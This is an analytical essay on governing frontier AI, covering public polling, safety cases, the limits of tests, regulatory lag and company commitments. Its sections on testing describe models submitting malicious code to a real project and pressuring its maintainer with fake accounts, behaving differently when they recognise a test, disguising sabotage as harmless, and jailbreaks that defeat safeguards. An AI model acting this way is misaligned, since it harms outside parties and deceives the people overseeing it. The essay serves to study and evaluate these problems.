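A condition on AI development has to specify the activity it covers, the test to be met, who judges the result and what follows from it. The polls mostly cover one or two of these. Demand Progress named the activity (public release) and a loose test (proof of safety), but "safe" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe or one in a hundred, and the question didn't specify who would judge the proof. Gallup found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed, but didn't ask which rules.

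Half of voters in a September 2026 poll said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), as did 64% of adults in a survey of 2,140 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A December poll for the news site Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown (Hashim and colleagues). A slowdown could be as short as Anthropic's 14-day wait or as long as a cap that delays superintelligence by five years.

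People also disagree about who should decide. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Quinnipiac later found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Two days after its interviews ended, President Trump announced an agreement under which the industry would police itself, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). That arrangement depends heavily on the people the public distrusts. But many people doubt politicians too. Labow reports that 39% thought neither party would handle AI well. Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked AI companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists.

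Foreign competition could also change people's answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they rank this against safety. Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% in May on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. Support for a halt that depends on a treaty is therefore less solid than the general figures suggest.

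Legislators would learn more from surveys that asked about specific trade-offs. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs people before asking for their views, and its questionnaire on AI described problems such as programs that broke regulations without being told to. A similar survey could ask whether people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe to get a cure for cancer five years sooner, then vary both numbers. It could also ask them to choose between a licence that delays each model by two months and an audit that causes no delay but cannot stop a release. The answers would be uncertain, since few people have much practice thinking about tiny probabilities, but they would concern the choice Congress has to make.

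Even a good survey would not amount to consent. A patient can refuse an operation that most people would accept, but nobody can refuse to live in a world with superintelligence. Democracies handle other shared risks by letting elected representatives set limits, often after consulting the public, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s. That is probably the best available method for AI within one country, but it gives no vote to people in India or Nigeria, who would share the danger of an American model and might gain more from medicines it helped develop.

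## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough

A limit on risk is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Nearly every condition on AI development depends on that judgement, whether a regulator is deciding on a licence or scientists are deciding whether to end a halt.

The usual format for the evidence is the safety case, a structured argument that some licensing proposals require. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI companies and governments have adopted the format, but they have much less evidence to put in it.

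### A safety case for biological weapons

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "This model adds no unacceptable risk". That claim is too broad to check directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. In the arguments, the developer explains why the narrow claims together establish the broad one. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the ways its reasoning could fail.

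The template is about cyberattacks, but it can be adapted to biology. A company might claim, for example, that its new model would not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon.

Experts first list the ways in which a novice might use the model to make a weapon. Nobody can let a novice try this, so the experts choose harmless tasks that need the same skills. Testers then give the model those tasks. They also train it on worked examples so that a low score reflects a lack of ability and not a refusal to help. If the model still does badly, the company concludes that it could not help with the weapon either. This conclusion needs four claims, which follow the standard form in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024).

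| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **The experts have found every easy route to the weapon (the weakest claim)** | Expert review and past cases | The model makes possible a route that nobody considered |
| **A model that fails the harmless tasks would also fail at the real ones** | Expert opinion, and trials with people of known skill | The tasks leave out a skill that matters |
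| **The model fails the tasks even after training** | Test scores | The testers did not draw out its full ability |
| **It will still fail while people are using it** | Repeated tests and controls on changes | A user adds better tools or retrains a copy |

Testers can strengthen the other three claims with more work, but no experiment can show that a list of routes to harm is complete. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest routes first, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible, but experts judge ease by what people find easy, and a model may be good at something people find hard. The claim therefore gets weaker as models improve. For new kinds of cyberattack, the Goemans template relies partly on monitoring after release. Monitoring would be a poor safeguard against a pathogen, because the first warning might be an outbreak.

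### When the model has the ability

In 2024, developers relied mainly on showing that their models lacked dangerous abilities, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). For biology, that argument began to fail in 2025, when several companies could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. They then had to show that their safeguards would keep the ability from people who would misuse it.

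*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could show that its model is safe enough from misuse. The company hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat its safeguards, and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much work.

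Suppose a novice needs 60 weeks to make a weapon without AI, and 5 in every 100 people who want to try would persist that long. An unprotected model reduces the work to 20 weeks, and 30 of the 100 people would persist. If defeating the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, the total is 50 weeks and 8 people would persist. Assuming that everyone who persists succeeds, the safeguards prevent 22 of the 25 extra successes.

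These figures are invented, and a real company would also have to guess some of them. Red-team results show how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. The calculation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues connects the two, but it uses experts' opinions about how long attackers would persist.

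Safeguards can also fail suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In the example, the extra 30 weeks would disappear and 30 people in 100 would persist again. The company therefore has to keep attacking its own safeguards after release and fix any weakness before the risk passes its limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that defences also vary greatly by company and type of danger. An attacker whom one model refuses can therefore try another.

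### Whether the model would misuse it

Safeguards such as isolation and monitoring can restrain both a model and its users. But if a model becomes able to get round them, its developer has to show that it would not do so. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. It is the hardest safety argument to make, because it concerns how a model will behave in circumstances nobody has tested.

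Tests can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, examiners can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. If companies then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave on almost 1,000 of them. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure with the same confidence would take about three million runs.

Even that calculation holds only if the model is not hiding its aims during tests. Cohen and colleagues feared that a capable planning agent would hide them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental advances in research. They expected developers to eventually rely on trusted AI advisers to judge other models, but someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

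### The UK investigation

Tests can still reveal serious problems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

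The Institute published its investigation in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. The model became more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. An examiner who had only interviewed the model would have formed a much better opinion of it. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct, although the size of the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

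The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the Institute and Anthropic disagreed on the explanation.

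A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might be more careful with real people. That possibility is only slightly reassuring, because Mythos 5 wrongly described a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that examiners treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its situation as a simulation.

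UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the Institute had already found this behaviour before OpenAI released the model. The result was a reason to doubt the model's trustworthiness, but it did not show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped the behaviour, because the Institute had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

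Examiners learn much more if they can read a model's private reasoning. In UK AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless. An examiner with only a customer's access would have missed this, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

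### Best and worst performance

A test score usually gives a model's average performance, but safety depends more on its best and worst. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One question asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

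If mistakes were spread evenly and at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. A small test can easily miss such a cluster, and then nobody learns of the weakness until the model is in use.

Kelly and colleagues chose only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the models' scores understate how reliable they are on easy questions in general. Individual people also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right. The exam contains nothing dangerous, but the same gap matters for safety.

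To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company needs to know the model's best performance. If the model gives useful help with one step of building a weapon only once in ten tries, an attacker who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it. The company needs to know the model's worst performance to show that safeguards hold or that the model is trustworthy. An average score can be falsely reassuring in both cases.

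### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

Testing has also become harder because models increasingly find loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that there are no accepted measures of loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two dangers that OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to assess. The institute argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can define cannot bind anyone until a measure exists.

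Loss of control is hard to test for partly because it depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. The UK investigation measured one tendency in one kind of task, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no evidence on how far their findings applied elsewhere. Recursive self-improvement is also hard to express as a single number. AI might write nearly all of a company's research code while research speeds up only slightly, because there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. A measure based on the share of work done by AI would then give a very different result from one based on speed.

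Legislators can instead limit something easier to count, such as research compute, but they will still not know how much danger remains.

### Two readings of weak tests

Supporters of licensing or a halt put the burden of proof on the developer, so they see weak tests as a reason to withhold approval. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limited version of this rule. It argues that the most important safety claims are often the hardest for outsiders to check. For example, a company may announce that outside experts found that its model gives no dangerous help with weapons, but not publish how they tested the model or what result would have counted as dangerous.

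One proposal for papers at a research conference would let companies show sensitive evidence to confidential reviewers. If even that was impossible, the claim could not support a conclusion that the model was fit for release. A regulator could reasonably adopt the same rule. It requires evidence that someone independent can check, which is far less than proof of safety.

Others think that laws should not be based on tests while the tests are weak. If a law rewards passing a test, companies will train their models to pass it. Customers and courts may then trust an official approval more than they should. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. They criticise AI safety cases for treating a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at the end of development. An aircraft engine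 is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the evidence.

Their alternative is to begin the safety case before training and continue it until the model is retired. To address the risk of biological weapons, the company would document what dangerous material was in the training data, how it trained the model to refuse requests, and what risk remained after each step. This would be better than a last-minute test. But AI developers don't understand what makes a design safe the way engineers do, so they would still depend heavily on tests.

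Under either reading, a regulator can treat passes and failures differently. A model that attacks outsiders in a realistic exercise has shown a fault, but one that behaves well may have recognised that it was in an exercise. The law could therefore attach consequences to failures now, without treating a pass as proof of safety. The regulator would have to keep many of its tests secret, as Kelly and colleagues do with about 80% of their questions. Otherwise, companies could fix only the faults it tests for.

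A pass should also carry more weight in some kinds of safety case than in others. If a model still fails at a task after thorough training on it, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise as a test is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

Evidence that tests work would be more useful than further evidence that they are poor, which would not settle the dispute because each side could cite it. A government could give several independent teams 40 models, half of them secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations. If the teams caught nearly all the faulty models and cleared nearly all the sound ones, supporters of withholding approval would have a reason to accept a passing result, and sceptics would have a reason to put the tests into law.

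Researchers could also repeat the UK exercises in a form that the later Claude models did not recognise as a test. If those models still almost never attacked, the case for trusting them would be much stronger. If they attacked about as often as Mythos 5, regulators would have to discount the earlier scores and review any release that depended on them.

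## Whether rules can keep up with AI progress

Good tests help only if a law specifies which ones the regulator should run and what it should do about the results. The models that legislators had in mind may be obsolete before that law takes effect. This delay between a change in technology and the rules that address it is called regulatory lag. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued more than a decade ago that the lag was growing because technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down.

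Acting sooner doesn't fully solve the problem because of the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cited in defence of disclosure. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it. AI has moved quickly towards that point. Few legislators could have said in 2020 what a frontier AI law should prevent. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

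Rules that lag behind technology can also be too strict. Amodei expects AI to produce many more promising drugs, which would have to wait for tests that regulators designed when most candidates failed. He worries more about old rules holding back progress in medicine than about their missing a danger, but for AI itself his worry is the reverse.

### How fast each side moves

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

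At that rate, the frontier would rise by 21 points during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. That is about the gap between GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, and GPT-5, and more than four times the gap between the last two records, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Epoch newsletter, 11 November 2026).

The most recent 21 points took less than twelve months, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Fable 5.2. That comparison overstates the pace, since Gemini 3 Pro was slightly below the trend line and Fable 5.2 well above it. It is unclear whether progress is accelerating. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend after its Mythos models, while Epoch's showed no speed-up as of August. One high score in November doesn't settle the question, because 174 is still just within the range expected from Epoch's trend.

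Index points don't measure danger, and they measure usefulness only indirectly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The UK AI Security Institute measures one dangerous ability, attacking company networks, by testing models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The Institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never beat the hardest range, but by December two other OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run, according to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

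The result doesn't mean that any customer could break into a well-guarded company, because the Institute had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the Institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". If the specialists who built the test misjudged how long it would last, legislators are unlikely to predict AI progress any better.

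Laws move on a different scale.

| | First proposed | Became law | Applies | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models** | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| **California SB 53** | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| **New York RAISE Act** | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
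| **SAFE AI Act, most measures** | December 2026 (draft) | January 2027 at the earliest | July 2028 at the earliest | 1 year 7 months |

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the long legislative process gave them time to do so. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

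SB 53 looks quick partly because it was a second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. Counting from then, California took 23 months to bring a law into force. SB 53 also requires much less than a licence would. A company can write a safety framework in a few months, but a government must write standards, build tests and hire examiners before it can approve models. At least some of SAFE's 18 months are therefore useful, and cutting them to three would probably produce a regulator with no standards to enforce.

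### Thresholds that age

Regulatory lag also weakens rules already in force, and compute thresholds become outdated particularly quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on Epoch's index, at 143. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145. That model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). To reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Alibaba would have had to train the model on more than 5,000 trillion tokens, over a hundred times what developers normally use. Even the EU's lower threshold would have required more than 500 trillion.

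Once a frontier model has an ability that the law is meant to control, developers may be able to put the same ability into models too small for the law to cover a year or two later. A small model that matches an old frontier model isn't necessarily dangerous, though, because the old model may not have been dangerous either.

Thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while answering. According to Bengio and colleagues, this computation has recently brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks. A user who pays for ten times as much of it may get much better results, while the training total stays the same. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, therefore considers rules tied only to training scale incomplete. Test results also depend on this computation, since a model that fails a dangerous task on a budget of $100 might succeed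 with $10,000. Examiners need to state the budget they used, and regulators have to raise the budget as computation gets cheaper.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold annually, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 by 2029, which is less than half the EU's present figure. That would cover many small developers. A revenue test could exempt them, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Compute thresholds are still useful for finding the newest and least understood models before anyone has tested them, but they are much worse for tracking an ability once it has spread.

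### One model a week

Even when a rule is up to date, people have to apply it. Epoch's data include 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together released 32 of them, or about one a week.

IFP recommends a budget for CAISI of at least $84 million a year, or roughly $1.6 million for each of those companies' models. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay six people for a year, which seems enough for a serious examination. But spending the budget this way would leave CAISI nothing for computing, developing new tests or advising officials. IFP also wants CAISI to help lead work on verification technology and write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

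CAISI could save effort by giving most releases a light check, since many are smaller versions of an existing model. Only four of the 58 releases set a new record on the index, about six weeks apart. A full review of each record-setting model would be manageable, though a model can be unusually good at hacking without setting a general record. Recruitment seems a bigger obstacle than the budget, because the people who can do this work are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

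### Faster rules and their price

Congress could pass a general law once and let an agency fill in the details, as SAFE would by letting CAISI write safety standards. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change the compute threshold without new legislation. Delegation saves years of negotiation, but American agencies must still normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Companies can then sue, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

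Delegation also gives unelected officials a lot of discretion. How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a political choice, so Congress could reasonably decide that itself and leave the choice of tests, which takes expertise, to the agency.

An emergency order can take effect within days. Hashim and colleagues note that SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue such orders, which makes the wait for its other measures less worrying. But officials would have little evidence to go on, so they would sometimes stop a harmless model, and they could use the power against a company they disliked. An order that lapsed after 60 days unless the government proved its case in court would limit both problems. Even a justified order stops only one model, and developers still wouldn't know what would make the next one acceptable.

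Legislators can avoid some of this discretion by writing triggers in advance, as in the if-then commitments that IFP favours. A law might require embedded evaluators in every company as soon as any model takes over a specified test network without help. Xavier proposes that such measures activate automatically. Triggers suit uncertain forecasts because a strict rule doesn't take effect if progress stalls and applies early if progress speeds up. Forecasts of automated AI research differ enough to make this valuable. IFP reports that METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated from a simple model that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Some forecasters expect the decisive advance in 2027.

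A trigger can fail. A legislator who had chosen the Institute's hardest range as a distant warning would have misjudged how far off it was. Companies could also game the official test, or the danger could appear in a form the test doesn't cover. An agency therefore needs some power to replace a broken trigger, which restores some of the discretion the trigger was meant to remove.

Expiry dates deal with rules that have become too strict, but they are risky when rules have become too weak, because a divided Congress could let the only safeguards lapse when the danger was greatest. A mandatory review is safer because the rule stays in force until somebody changes it. Xavier suggests reviewing governance arrangements every three or six months. At the present pace, the frontier would move 3.5 points in three months or 7 in six, compared with 28 before a two-year expiry date.

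Private standard-setters don't have to wait for a legislature, but they can be slow too, as the late European standards show. Using them also makes the rules less legitimate, because the companies that can afford to send experts to every meeting have the most influence over the text. A government could pay for independent experts to take part, and it could keep the right to reject a standard, though its own review would use up some of the time saved.

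AI-assisted oversight is the only one of these remedies whose capacity grows as AI improves. A regulator could use AI models to read incident reports, search a company's logs for signs of sabotage, or run thousands of tests overnight. This would greatly help it keep up with weekly releases. But an AI examiner may share the faults of the model it examines, especially if the same company made both, and the regulator would depend on the industry for its main tool. It seems sensible to use AI to find problems that people can then confirm, but not yet to let one AI model approve another.

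Governments can also slow the technology. The gap between AI and the rules equals the speed of progress multiplied by the delay. To keep that gap to five points over 18 months, a government would have to hold the frontier to about 3.3 points a year, which is slower than the pace before reasoning models. Halving both the speed and the delay, to 7 points a year and nine months, would achieve nearly the same result. Slowing AI therefore works much better alongside faster rules than as a substitute for them. It also means going without whatever the delayed models would have done, which is a serious mistake if they would have been safe.

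### Learning while regulating

Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer or helps people learn something. Economists have studied how fast a society should adopt a risky technology while still learning about the risk.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so people grow more confident in the technology simply by waiting.

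"Regulating Transformative Technologies" (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) proves that, in its model, society should adopt a new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm, and usually speed up later. If the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because when very rapid growth is expected, society loses little from a short delay compared with what a disaster would destroy.

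In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the affected sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. With these figures, their formula gives the following shares of the economy that should have adopted the new technology.

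| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| **30** | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| **40** | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| **50** | 2% | 100% | 58% |

These dates depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions that damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities and that people learn just as much whether or not anyone uses it. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement favours faster adoption. The model concerns the spread of AI through the economy, so it doesn't directly show how fast companies should build stronger AI systems. It does support what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which the government keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They prove that if firms ignore part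 of the harm, some version of this policy is always better than leaving them alone.

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. Both use and time seem to matter for learning, since customers discover some faults by using AI and researchers need time to understand them.

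In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that knows at least as much about the technology as its regulator does, and that gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at how far it would go itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as it learns more.

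Suppose the regulator would go to level 10 this year and, if nothing went wrong, to level 15 next year, and it sets those levels as caps. If the company privately discovers a fault, it can stop at level 7 without paying anything. The company is more eager to advance than society is, so any fault serious enough to stop it would also have given the regulator reason to stop. The caps prevent the company from going too far without discouraging it from being careful.

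Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better result than an adaptive speed limit, whatever the company learns and however eager it is. If the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A tax alone would not be enough. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that losses can be unbounded without a hard limit, because a company may keep finding just enough good news to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop.

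These are strong results, but they don't show how strict the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. In June, before the summer's incidents, they thought AI might still be some way from needing one. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced and impose a penalty that no company would risk. It covers only one company, which leaves out the possibility that a rival takes the lead while that company waits.

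The most important assumption about regulatory lag is that the regulator can change the speed limit as soon as it learns something new. If Congress took 18 months to change it, companies would be obeying a limit based on evidence from models several generations old. A speed limit would therefore need an agency that could revise it within weeks, and most legislatures don't like to give agencies that much discretion.

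## Whether companies and governments keep the conditions

Even a speed limit that an agency can revise within weeks is useless if companies can ignore it without serious consequences. The laws are only starting to apply, so most evidence of whether companies keep to conditions comes from their voluntary promises. Anthropic made the best-known of these promises and withdrew it in February 2026.

### Promises to act if a danger appears

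Company safety policies consist largely of if-then commitments. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer usually announces how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what level of ability will trigger a response, and which protections it will then add. They compare these commitments to a fire-resistant building code, which prevents fires, rather than to a fire escape.

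Under the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work on it continues. If it crosses a "red line", for instance by making it easier to obtain harmful biological agents, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. The EU's Code of Practice requires at least one of a company's risk tiers to describe abilities that no current model has. This is useful because the company has to plan for a danger before it has a product to protect.

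The weakness of a voluntary policy is that the company draws the line, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can move it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for biological laboratories. Under the policy, if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

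The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model under the next level of safeguards. But it met its condition partly by rewriting it. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Few companies could stop such theft, so the change may have been realistic.

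Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The company mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and a separate list of recommended measures for the whole industry.

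The argument about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and presumably knew that rivals might not stop. The argument about unclear tests is more troubling, because a pause was supposed to protect people when the evidence was ambiguous. If a company drops its commitment in those cases, it was only committed to pausing when the evidence was clear.

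California's SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it allows companies to weaken their frameworks. The state can therefore enforce a company's current commitments, but not those it made three years ago and has since dropped.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

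It is fair to criticise Anthropic for going back on its promise to pause, but the company was open to that criticism because it had promised more than most of its competitors. If critics punish only broken promises, companies will learn to make vague ones. Anthropic has also kept at least one recent commitment. Amodei promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and the company had begun working with them by the end of November. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, but that is much harder for outsiders to check.

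### How researchers have scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments under President Biden, starting in July 2023. They used a detailed rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

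A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its word. The company may still have kept it. It might guard its weights well and say nothing, partly to avoid helping thieves. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that only the company can check.

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and twelve had published safety frameworks when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

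This test is stricter than the Seoul commitments, since the companies never promised to manage risk as well as an airline does. It also measures what the frameworks contain, so a company could score badly and still follow its own framework. The two studies suggest that companies usually produce the frameworks they promised, but that these often commit them to little.

Chinese companies' promises are similarly hard to check. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

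### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a new set of promises, which news reports and the White House have called by two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the signed document under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both names refer to the same text, since the date, the signatories and the four commitments are the same.

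The second name reflects an order that Trump signed that day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord therefore concerns AI in general, not only systems smarter than people.

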